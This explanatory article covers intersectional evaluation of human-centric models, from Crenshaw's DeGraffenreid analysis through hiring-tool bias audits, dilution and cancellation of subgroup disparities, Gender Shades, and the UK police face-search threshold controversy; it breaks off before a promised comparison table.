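# Intersectional performance analysis of human-centric models: why combined groups matter and how to choose them

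## What intersectional evaluation is and where the idea came from

Intersectional evaluation measures how well a model works for people who share two or more characteristics, such as older Black women, rather than only for women, Black people and older people separately. It concerns human-centric models, whose inputs, outputs or decisions are about people, such as models for face recognition, speech recognition or screening job applications. The name comes from American legal scholarship. Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, used "intersectionality" to describe a gap in discrimination law, and machine learning researchers adopted the idea about thirty years later.

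For example, the recruitment software vendor HireVue offers an assessment that sorts applicants into a bottom, middle or top tier. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers who use such tools to publish a "bias audit". The audit must report each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are selected, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. The New York law sets no pass mark, but US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb.

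DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023) pooled applications to several employers from 2021 and 2022. These are some of its results for a test of adaptability, taken by applicants for internships and graduate jobs:

| Group | Applicants | Share in middle or top tier | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 7,161 | 0.68 | comparison group |
| Women | 3,884 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
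| Asian applicants (lowest ratio by ethnicity) | 4,602 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Applicants of two or more races | 300 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Men of two or more races | 99 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Women of two or more races | 63 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

By gender the tool passes comfortably, and by ethnicity it passes too. Women of two or more races fall just under the line. (Black women, as it happens, had the highest ratio of any combined group, 1.01.)

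The 0.79 may well be chance, though, because the group has only 63 applicants. By rough arithmetic, one more woman in the upper tiers would have lifted the ratio above 0.8, and in the same audit, women of two or more races had ratios of 0.95 and 0.96 on HireVue's tests of communication and dependability. The combined table also leaves out 288 applicants whose gender or ethnicity was unknown, more than four times the size of the group. Still, someone who had read only the separate comparisons by gender and by ethnicity would have had no reason to examine this group's results.

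Combined tables do not always show something new. In an audit that the accounting firm PwC (2026) published from its own application records, Asian applicants had the lowest ratio by ethnicity, 0.81. When they were split by sex, Asian men and Asian women each had the same ratio. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of 116 New York audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, and that all of these low ratios came from breakdowns by race or by race and sex together.

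An attribute is any one characteristic by which an evaluator sorts people, such as gender, ethnicity, age, language, skin tone or disability. People who share values of two or more attributes form a combined group, which research papers usually call an "intersectional subgroup". Disaggregated evaluation measures performance separately for different groups, instead of only on average. A single-attribute audit does this for one attribute at a time, so such an audit of the adaptability test would have produced only the ratios of 0.95 and 0.92.

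### Error rates

A selection rate records what a tool did. It leaves open whether the tool was right, and for that the evaluator needs to know the truth about each person, or some acceptable stand-in for it. Suppose a screening tool judges 100 applicants from one combined group, 40 of whom could in fact do the job. A confusion matrix sets the tool's decisions against the facts (the numbers are invented):

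| | Tool advances | Tool rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the job | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Not suited | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that the tool misses, here 8 of the 40 suited applicants, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it wrongly flags, here 6 of the 60 unsuited applicants, or 10%. Both rates divide by a row total, the number of applicants who were actually suited or unsuited. Two other rates divide by a column total, the number the tool advanced or rejected. The false discovery rate is the share of advanced applicants who were unsuited, 6 of 38, or about 16%. The false omission rate is the share of rejected applicants who were suited, 8 of 62, or about 13%.

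A second group also has 100 people, 40 of them suited. The tool again advances 38, but this time 20 are suited and 18 are not. The selection rates are identical, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But the false negative rate is 50%, compared with 20% in the first group, and the false positive rate is 30%, compared with 10%. The New York audits report selection rates or scoring rates, so they could not detect this kind of difference, for combined groups or any others.

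### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

Crenshaw's essay appeared in a law journal and starts from three lawsuits. It argues that courts, and much feminist and antiracist politics, understood disadvantage as happening along one axis at a time. In practice, they pictured sex discrimination as what happens to white women and race discrimination as what happens to Black men or the Black middle class, so a Black woman could count on protection only where her experience matched that of one of these groups.

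In the best known of the three lawsuits, five Black women sued General Motors and the United Automobile Workers over the "last hired, first fired" layoff rule at the company's St. Louis plant, arguing that it prolonged the effects of earlier discrimination. According to Crenshaw's summary of the evidence, General Motors hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a seniority-based layoff.

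The appeal opinion, the Eighth Circuit's *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), has more detail and a slightly different starting point. Before 1970 the plant employed only one Black woman, as a janitor. It kept women off nearly all assembly work until May 1970, citing state laws that limited their hours. Some women worked in the cushion room, which made seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. General Motors then hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974, during a recession, it cut the workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378. Every Black woman except the janitor lost her job, including Emma DeGraffenreid, who had first applied in 1968 and had worked there for seven months.

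In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled against the five women without a trial. It reasoned that General Motors had employed women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so the seniority rule did not perpetuate past sex discrimination. It thought the women had a viable race claim but wanted to merge it with another suit against the company, *Mosley v. General Motors*. The court would not let them sue as Black women. In a passage that Crenshaw quotes, it said they could claim race or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It worried that allowing combined claims would create new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

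A single-attribute audit follows much the same steps as the court did. The auditor checks whether women are being hired, finds that they are, and moves on to the next attribute. The audit misses that these women are white because it never checks sex and race together. The comparison fits sex better than race, since the court never found the company's record on race acceptable and only referred that question to another case, *Mosley*. The referral did little to help. The judge in *Mosley* refused to merge the suits, and although the plaintiffs there later won in part, Crenshaw notes that their case did not consider the seniority system. As a result, neither court addressed the harm specific to Black women.

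The Eighth Circuit did not fully endorse the district court's reasoning. It upheld the result on other grounds, after two Supreme Court rulings that protected neutral seniority systems even where they preserved the effects of earlier discrimination, and it revived part of the case. Other courts held that the Civil Rights Act protects Black women as a distinct group. Crenshaw's point still holds, because even those courts treated the claim as unusual. A white man who alleges reverse discrimination also combines race and sex, but she could find no court that had rejected such a claim for that reason.

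In the other two cases, which people who design evaluations tend to overlook, the courts made the opposite mistake and treated Black women as too distinct to represent a wider group. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter* a Black woman complained about promotions at a firm where, over three years, white men held at least 70% of first-level supervisory posts and Black women never more than 2.2%. The court would not let her represent women in general, since she had complained as a Black woman. She could then use only the statistics on Black women, and those numbers were too small, because promoting two Black women would have brought the group up to its expected share. In *Payne v. Travenol* the court found extensive race discrimination and awarded the Black women at the plant back pay and seniority, but it had barred the women who sued from representing Black men, and the men received nothing.

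In one case the court refused to treat Black women as a distinct group, while in the other two the courts found them too distinct to represent a larger group, even though the women in *Travenol* won a remedy for themselves. Crenshaw anticipates the charge of inconsistency and answers with the traffic intersection analogy that gave the theory its name. A person standing in an intersection can be hit by a car from any direction, or by cars from several directions at once. Black women may likewise experience discrimination much as white women do, much as Black men do, or in both ways together, which she calls double discrimination. Sometimes they experience it "as Black women", in a form that is not the sum of race and sex discrimination.

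*Moore* and *Travenol* show why results for combined groups should not replace results for single attributes such as gender or ethnicity. A group of 63 applicants may be too small to prove anything by itself, but the data for all women, or for all applicants of one ethnicity, are large enough to prove a good deal about treatment that the group's members share with others.

### The Model Cards proposal

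The idea moved from law into machine learning practice mainly through documentation. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a computer science conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model should come with a one- or two-page record of its purpose, how its developers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. They had in mind a series of failures discovered only after release, including the errors on darker-skinned women that the 2018 Gender Shades audit had found in commercial face analysis.

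The card divides the model's quantitative results into "unitary results", which give performance for each factor separately, and "intersectional results", which give performance for combinations of factors. A factor can be a group of people, an instrument such as the type of camera, or a condition such as poor light, so a card might in principle report performance for people with dark skin in a dim room. Which groups to include depends on the model's intended use. The proposal also includes confidence intervals, ranges that show how uncertain each estimated rate is, because every further split leaves fewer people in each group.

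One of the worked examples is a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities, whose faces annotators had labelled as male or female and as young or old. The model had a higher false negative rate for men, meaning it missed a larger share of men's smiles than of women's. Older men had a much higher false discovery rate than any other group, meaning that when the model reported a smile on an older man's face, it was wrong unusually often. The first result is unitary and the second intersectional, and they describe different errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest further training on pictures of older men as a possible way to reduce the imbalance, and they advise using the model where catching a smile matters more than ruling one out. Which error matters more can also depend on a person's position. The operator of a surveillance system wants few misses, while the people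 under surveillance have more reason to want few false alarms. The dataset had no labels for race or skin type, a limitation the card lists, so the model could not be evaluated on the combinations that Gender Shades had just shown to matter.

Mitchell and colleagues retell the DeGraffenreid case to explain why combinations matter. In their version, the judges observed that General Motors hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. The judges overlooked that the secretaries were all white and the factory workers all men, which left Black women no chance of a job there. This does not match the record. The five plaintiffs had all worked at the plant, and they sued over losing those jobs. The Eighth Circuit describes women working in the plant's cushion room before 1970, and its account of the facts does not mention secretaries.

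The retelling fits a two-by-two table with one empty cell, which makes the problem easy to see. The actual case is harder to put in a table, because a count of new hires in 1973 would have shown 137 Black women, by far the most in the plant's history, and would have looked like progress. Black women were harmed because the plant had kept them out for years and then dismissed the most recent hires first, under a rule that mentioned neither race nor sex.

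### Two senses of the word

That difference matters throughout the subject because "intersectional" has come to mean two things. It can mean a way of cross-tabulating data, in which the analyst picks two or more attributes and computes a rate for every combination. Any attributes will do, and the worst-served group may turn out to be older men. It can also mean a theory about how systems of disadvantage act together. At the St. Louis plant those systems included state labour laws that restricted women, an employer that filled the jobs open to women with white women, and a union contract that rewarded long service. A cross-tabulation of the 1974 layoffs would have shown clearly that Black women bore them, but not why.

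Crenshaw was writing about theory, and she did not think a finer breakdown would be enough. She argued that the exclusion she described cannot be cured "simply by including Black women within an already established analytical structure" and that the structure itself has to change. Model cards add rows to an existing table, which is a more modest task that an engineer can complete.

Some recent work tries to bring the two closer by treating a line from the essay as a hypothesis. Crenshaw wrote that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a study of how language models treat people of different identities, estimates the separate effect of each identity, adds the effects to predict the response to a pair, and tests whether the observed response departs from that prediction. It screens every pair of attributes for such departures,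 which are called interactions. The test is precise but covers only part of what the essay describes. In double discrimination, one practice works against Black people, another works against women, and a Black woman meets both. The combined effect can exactly equal the sum, and the test does not flag such cases because it looks only for departures from the sum. Critics of the cross-tabulating sense go further and doubt that any table of groups can capture the theory.

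## How results for one attribute at a time hide harm to combined groups

The error rate that an audit gives for women is an average. It mixes the rate for majority women with the rate for minority women, and the larger group counts for more. Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama (2023), in *Intersectional Fairness*, write this out for any group that a further attribute splits in two:

rate for the whole group = (share in part 1 × rate in part 1) + (share in part 2 × rate in part 2)

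The argument starts with success rates and extends to accuracy, precision, and false positive and false negative rates. The shares must be calculated over the same cases as the rate, so for a false negative rate they include only actual positives.

The combined groups also have to include everyone in the larger group, and in real audits they do not always do so. In the HireVue audit, the rates for men and women of two or more races average 0.63, but the rate for all applicants of two or more races is 0.67. The difference must come from 138 applicants who appear in neither combined group, presumably because their gender was unknown.

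### Dilution

Suppose a model judges 1,000 people, with these error rates (the numbers are invented):

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 5% of 400 | 5% of 400 | 5% of 800 |
| Minority | 5% of 150 | 35% of 50 | 12.5% of 200 |
| All | 5% of 550 | 8.3% of 450 | 6.5% of 1,000 |

A single-attribute audit includes only the last row and the last column of the table. The error rate is 35% for minority women and 5% for everyone else. Because minority women make up only one in nine women, their extra 30 percentage points add just 3.3 points to the rate for women. They make up a quarter of the minority, so they add 7.5 points to the minority's rate.

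This audit would show a gap, 12.5% against 5%, but an auditor would conclude from it that the model works badly for minority people, which is wrong for three-quarters of them. If the developer then collected more data from the minority as a whole, most of the new examples would probably come from men, for whom the model already works as well as it does for anyone else.

The published figures also say little about how bad things are for minority women. An error rate of 12.5% among 200 minority people means 25 errors. Minority women could account for all 25, and since there are 50 of them, their error rate could be as high as 50%. It could also be zero. Each row below produces exactly the same single-attribute results:

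| Minority women | Minority men | Majority women | Majority men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| 35% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0% | 16.7% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

A combined group's error rate cannot exceed the error rate for one of its attributes divided by the group's share of the people with that attribute. Here the minority figure gives a limit of 12.5% ÷ 0.25, or 50%, and the figure for women gives a looser limit of 75%. The limit weakens as the group gets smaller, and disappears if the group is small enough. If only 25 of the 200 minority people were women, the model could be wrong about every one of them. Readers therefore can't calculate even the 50% limit without the size of the combined group, which auditors who report one attribute at a time have no particular reason to publish.

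### Cancellation and reversal

Cancellation, unlike dilution, leaves no sign of the harm in the published rates. Suppose four groups are the same size, and the model makes errors on 20% of majority men, 0% of majority women, 0% of minority men and 20% of minority women. The error rate is then 10% for men, women, the majority and the minority.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example. Race and gender are independent and each is split evenly, and a classifier gives a positive label only to Black men and white women. It labels half of men, women, Black people and white people positive, yet it labels every Black man positive and no Black woman. If the true labels are random, the false positive rates also match on each attribute. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering and point out that it can be inadvertent. Training a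 model to equalise rates between men and women, and between Black and white people, does not penalise such a pattern.

Dilution and cancellation are both possible because single-attribute results don't determine the results for combined groups. In any two-by-two table of errors, one can add an error for minority women and another for majority men, remove one each from minority men and majority women, and leave every row and column total unchanged. Even when the group sizes are known, the single-attribute results leave one quantity undetermined. This number grows quickly with more attributes. Three yes-or-no attributes define eight combined groups, but the overall rate and the single-attribute rates give only four independent figures. Ten attributes define 1,024 groups but give only eleven figures.

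When combined groups differ in size, a single-attribute result can identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) adapt well-known medical figures into an example about university admissions. The university admits 93% of gender A and 87% of gender B among applicants of race 1, and 73% and 69% among applicants of race 2. Gender A has the higher rate within each race, but the overall rates are 78% for gender A and 83% for gender B. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, occurs because three-quarters of gender A applicants belong to race 2, where admission rates are lower, while three-quarters of gender B applicants belong to race 1. An audit by gender would report a disadvantage for gender A, although applicants of gender B and race 2 have the lowest admission rate.

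### Evidence from real data

These examples are all constructed, and models trained on real data might not behave this way. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, using four datasets on crime in US communities, law students' bar exams, school performance and census income. They trained some models to equalise false positive rates on each attribute separately and others to equalise them across a very large family of subgroups. On three of the datasets, the models equalised on each attribute separately did much worse on the subgroup measure.

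The exception was the law school data, where making a model fair on each attribute also made it fair to subgroups, with little more needed. Having few protected attributes does not ensure low risk, since the law school data has four and the census income data, where the difference was large, has only three. Single-attribute training also reduced subgroup unfairness on every dataset except the school one, though by less. Some of the remaining gaps were small. On the school data, the best single-attribute model left a violation equivalent to a gap of 2 percentage points for a group making up a tenth of the data. The subgroups in this study also include any that a linear rule over the attributes can pick out, so the results do not isolate simple combinations such as Black women. All the measurements come from the data used for training.

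A more direct case involves COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. Germino, Moniz and Chawla (2025), in *Intersectional Divergence*, trained a model to predict people's COMPAS scores from demographic data and arrest history, and measured its average error:

| | White | Non-white | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.289 | 0.286 | 1.0% |
| Men | 0.290 | 0.294 | −1.4% |
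| Women | 0.287 | 0.252 | 13.9% |

The model looks even when results are split by race alone, but among women the gap between racial groups is nearly 14%. That gap barely shows in the race-only results because women are only about a fifth of the dataset, which dilutes it, and because the small gap among men runs the other way, which cancels some of it.

Germino and colleagues treat this as hidden unfairness, but three of the four groups have almost the same error. The model is more accurate for the fourth group, non-white women. It is unclear whether that is an advantage, because the model predicts a risk score and not what the person went on to do. The comparison has no confidence intervals, and the test set contained fewer than 400 women. In the same study, splitting by sex greatly changed the race gap for a model of income, where it was 49% among men and 3% in the opposite direction among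 women. Splitting by sex made little difference for a model of law students' undergraduate grades, where the gaps were 16% and 13%.

### Why parity carries over in only one direction

A merged group's error rate is an average of the rates of the groups in it, so it can't fall outside their range. If every combined group has an error rate between 8% and 10%, then so do women, men, the majority and the minority. Filippi and colleagues prove more generally that merging groups never widens the gap between the best and worst groups. The same holds for ratios, so a tool that selects every combined group at no less than 0.8 times the rate of the most selected one also satisfies the four-fifths rule for gender and for ethnicity. The reverse is not true, because large differences between combined groups can cancel out in the averages for gender and ethnicity.

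Foulds and colleagues prove this one-way implication for their measure, which compares groups by ratios of outcome probabilities. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to true positive and false positive rates.

Some measures can show a smaller gap for combined groups than for a single attribute. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by the group's size, so a gap that all women share counts for less when women are split into several smaller groups. When Foulds and colleagues applied that measure to COMPAS data, gender alone scored 0.066, worse than the 0.060 for race and gender together.

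For parity among combined groups to guarantee parity on each attribute, the table must also include every combined group. Evaluators often leave out groups too small to measure, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* that parity among the remaining groups then no longer provides that guarantee. Their training method therefore requires parity both among the larger combined groups and on each single attribute. Auditors have the same reason to publish both sets of results.

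### When single-attribute results do limit combined ones

Single-attribute results are more informative when the attributes act separately, a condition that *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (Molina and Loiseau, 2022) defines precisely. If gender and ethnicity are statistically independent both among all applicants and among those a tool selects, the impact ratios for the two attributes multiply. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.85 for women and 0.85 for the minority then selects minority women at 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, times the rate for majority men. The tool satisfies the four-fifths rule on each attribute but fails it on the combination. In this case, an auditor could calculate the failure from the single-attribute results.

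Results for one attribute at a time can hide harm to combined groups even when the attributes are independent in the population. In the cancellation example, gender and ethnicity are independent among the people judged because the four groups are equal in size. But among the people the model gets wrong, every woman belongs to the minority and every man to the majority. Molina and Loiseau give a milder example, in which selection rates are even on both attributes but are 3/4 for two of the combined groups and 1/4 for the other two.

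Their main result also requires independence among rejected applicants, and they concede that real data almost never meets these conditions. For a yes-or-no decision, algebra shows that two attributes can be independent in the population, among the selected and among the rejected only if at least one of them makes no difference to selection.

For the general case Molina and Loiseau prove a bound that holds for most comparisons between people. It works with logarithms of the ratios between groups, so that multiplying becomes adding:

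bound = sum of the largest single-attribute disparities + 2√2 × s / √δ

Here s measures how far the attributes are from independence, and is zero when the conditions hold exactly. A comparison is a random draw of two people with the same outcome, and δ is the share of comparisons allowed to exceed the bound. With δ at 0.1, the value used in the experiments, an s of 0.1 multiplies the permitted ratio by about 2.4.

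The exempt share is a bigger problem for small groups. In the dilution example, where the outcome is whether the model made an error, comparisons between a minority woman and anyone else are about 9% of the total. All the other groups have the same error rate, so a standard that covers 90% of comparisons would count the model as perfectly fair.

Molina and Loiseau tested their approach on about 2.5 million records from the 1990 US census, using a model that predicted poverty. They used twelve sets of eight attributes, including sex, being Hispanic and not speaking English at home. They acknowledge that the bounds were loose. Adding up the single-attribute disparities, with no penalty term, came reasonably close to the worst combined disparity on average. But on artificial data with ten attributes and randomly generated probabilities, the same sum was close to zero and did not reveal the disparities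 between combined groups. To find out which situation applies, an auditor has to estimate s. That requires records of several attributes for the same person, though fewer records than measuring every combined group directly.

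## What audits of face analysis found

Measuring combined groups directly requires a test set with enough people in each, which the standard collections of face photographs did not have in 2017. IJB-A, a US government benchmark built to be geographically diverse, included only about 22 darker-skinned women among its 500 people (4.4%). For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) therefore assembled a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that had many women in parliament and whose populations were towards opposite ends of the skin colour range. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the three darkest types counted as "darker". The resulting set had about 271 darker women, 318 darker men, 296 lighter women and 385 lighter men.

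They ran the portraits through three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. These were the error rates:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
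| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A single-attribute audit of IBM's product would have found error rates of 20.3% for women and 22.4% for people with darker skin. But the product was wrong about more than one in three darker women, where random guessing would be wrong about half the time. It was wrong about only about one of the 385 lighter men, a gap too large to be due to chance. A rough calculation puts the 95% confidence interval for the error rate on darker women at 29% to 40%.

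The Face++ results are a real example of dilution. Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so the whole gap in error rates between skin types (16.5% for darker skin and 4.7% for lighter skin) came from women. Splitting the results by skin type alone would suggest that the product works badly for darker-skinned people in general.

The labels "true positive rate" and "positive predictive value" appear to be swapped in the published tables, which changes what "error rate" means. Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value. For women, that would be the false discovery rate, the share of faces called female that belonged to men. Their own numbers don't fit this definition. They report that Microsoft's product made no errors on South African men, but the row labelled "true positive rate" gives 84.2% for darker men there, which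 would mean that it missed 16% of them. If the labels are switched, the figures agree. The product then recognised every darker man as a man, and 84.2% of the darker faces it called male were men's. On this reading, IBM's 34.7% error rate is the share of darker women whom the product called men.

### The South African check

Most of the darker faces came from African parliaments and most of the lighter ones from European parliaments, whose portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. The products' errors on darker women might therefore have been due to poor photographs rather than to skin type and gender. To test this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and consistent and the 437 members had the widest spread of skin types of any parliament in the set.

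| South African members | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 23.8% | 36.0% | 33.1% |
| Darker men | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Lighter women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The pattern holds, and it is starker for Microsoft, since all of its errors were on darker women. The comparison with lighter women is weak because there were only about 27 of them. A true error rate of 10% could have produced no errors in a group that small, but even 10% is well below the rates for darker women.

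The check makes differences between parliaments' photographs an unlikely explanation, but it does not identify the cause. Default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin, which could affect even portraits taken in the same room. Buolamwini and Gebru also suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a woman, that were rare in the training data. They expected higher error rates on everyday photographs because official portraits are among the easiest face images to analyze.

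### Re-audits, and the move to face recognition

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had updated their products, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. The second audit added Amazon and Kairos, whose products misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women, although their overall error rates were 8.7% and 6.6%.

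Publishing results for a combined group evidently pushed the named companies to fix a problem they could have fixed earlier. Their competitors had read the same paper but still had the problem. How much the named companies' products improved is less certain, because the companies knew by then that the auditors would use parliamentary portraits, and a product can improve more on those than on faces in general.

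Guessing gender is also a minor use of face analysis. Police forces and border agencies use face recognition, which compares one face with others to identify people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 recognition algorithms for *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (2019), by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka. The rate of false positives, in which an algorithm matches two different people, often differed between groups by a factor of ten or more, and varied much more than the rate of misses. When algorithms searched a database of US police mugshots, false positive rates were higher for African American women. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups, so the gap was not inevitable.

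### The UK police face search

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, and they run around 25,000 face searches a month. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera. Software made by Cognitec scores the picture's similarity to each stored face and returns the best matches. It can also apply a face-match threshold, the minimum score a match needs to be returned.

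In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested this software on photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody images. The images came in equal numbers from women and men of the three largest ethnic groups in both the population and the arrest records. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

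The trouble starts when the person is not in the database, because any face the software returns is then the wrong one. The false positive identification rate is the share of such searches that return at least one face above the threshold. The last row of this table gives the opposite measure, the share of searches for people who *are* in the database that find them:

| Face-match threshold | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
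|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Black subjects | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
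| Correct matches found | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black subjects overall, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The rate for Black men was below the average for all subjects, yet the results by ethnicity alone would have placed them in the worst-served group.

The gender gap among Black subjects is statistically significant. Among Asian subjects at the same threshold, the gap is reversed, with men at 5.3% and women at 3.0%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.7, Asian women have the higher rate. The figure for Black women is imprecise because it is based on 60 people. Its standard error of 2.6 points implies a range of roughly 5% to 15%.

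### How the threshold decides what an audit sees

An auditor who tested this software only at a threshold of 0.9 would report no false positives for anyone. At 0.7, with the same photographs, the auditor would find that 72% of searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else. Incorrect matches tend to score higher in searches for Black women than in other searches, so lowering the threshold produces false positives for Black women first.

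At a setting of 0.85, Black women already have the highest rate, 1.2%, but the National Physical Laboratory judged the differences between groups too small to count as significant. Its criteria treat a system as equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant. This test is lenient when a group has 60 members, because it can easily miss a real difference.

The threshold also changes how large the disparity looks. At 0.8, the rate for Black women is almost 100 times the rate for white women, a comparison that appeared in press reports. But the white women's rate of 0.1% probably reflects a single search, so the ratio could easily have been 50 or 200. At 0.7, the ratio drops to about five, while the difference grows from 10 percentage points to 57. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the system fairer by ratio but much less fair by difference, and the difference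 is closer to what Black women in the database would experience.

Raising the threshold also makes the software miss more people who are in the database. At 0.9 it failed to find 17% of Black men, 10% of Black women and 1% of Asian men. The differences between the three ethnic groups were statistically significant, but the gap between Black men and Black women narrowly missed significance. A missed match may hurt the victim of a crime or the family of a missing person, but it rarely hurts the person in the picture.

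False positives harm people whose photographs are already in the database, because they may become suspects in a crime they had nothing to do with. The wrong faces usually come from the same group as the person in the submitted picture, so the mix of pictures that police submit also affects who is wrongly returned. The laboratory modelled this at a threshold of 0.7. If police submitted equal numbers of pictures from all six groups, Black women would make up 37% of the wrongly returned top candidates and white men 4%. If the mix matched arrest numbers, those shares would be 9% and 29%.

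The laboratory concludes that the mix of pictures can matter more than bias in the algorithm. In the arrest scenario, however, Black women still make up 9% of the wrong candidates, roughly nine times their share of the arrests used in the calculation (about 1%). White men account for 69% of those arrests and 29% of the wrong candidates. The real imbalance may be smaller, because the test database held as many Black women as white men, and the police database presumably does not.

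### What police forces did about the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The council's documents record that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" across race, age and gender, and that the share of searches producing a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. In remarks quoted by the news site DESIblitz, the council's lead for the database later defended the reversal as a way to "best protect the public from those who could cause harm".

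The fall from 56% to 14% includes both correct and incorrect matches, so it doesn't measure how many real suspects the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7 in every 100 correct matches. Either many of the matches the police lost were wrong, or pictures from real investigations score far lower than the volunteers' clear photographs. Both explanations are plausible, and police could test them by checking a sample of the lost matches against the outcome of each case.

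The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test gives a clue. It states that the software finds a true match in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's figures, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where false positives for Black women become frequent. The Home Office says the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

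The laboratory's test also doesn't show how the software performs at the police's scale. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test one, so each search has many more chances to turn up a lookalike, and pictures from security cameras are often poor. The test covers only the software's output, but the Home Office stresses that a trained operator and then an investigating officer must review every match, and that a match counts as intelligence rather than evidence.

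The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), did not know about the bias until late November 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this "disappointing", given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Ministers had known since October 2024, according to a government statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*.

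### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tests it on the same volunteers. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest score for a wrong face was 3,051, so any threshold between the two produces no errors in any group. Cognitec's software could also avoid every false positive, but only by missing 8% of the people it should have found.

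Outside that band, differences between groups return. These are the false positive identification rates at settings where the two algorithms have similar overall rates:

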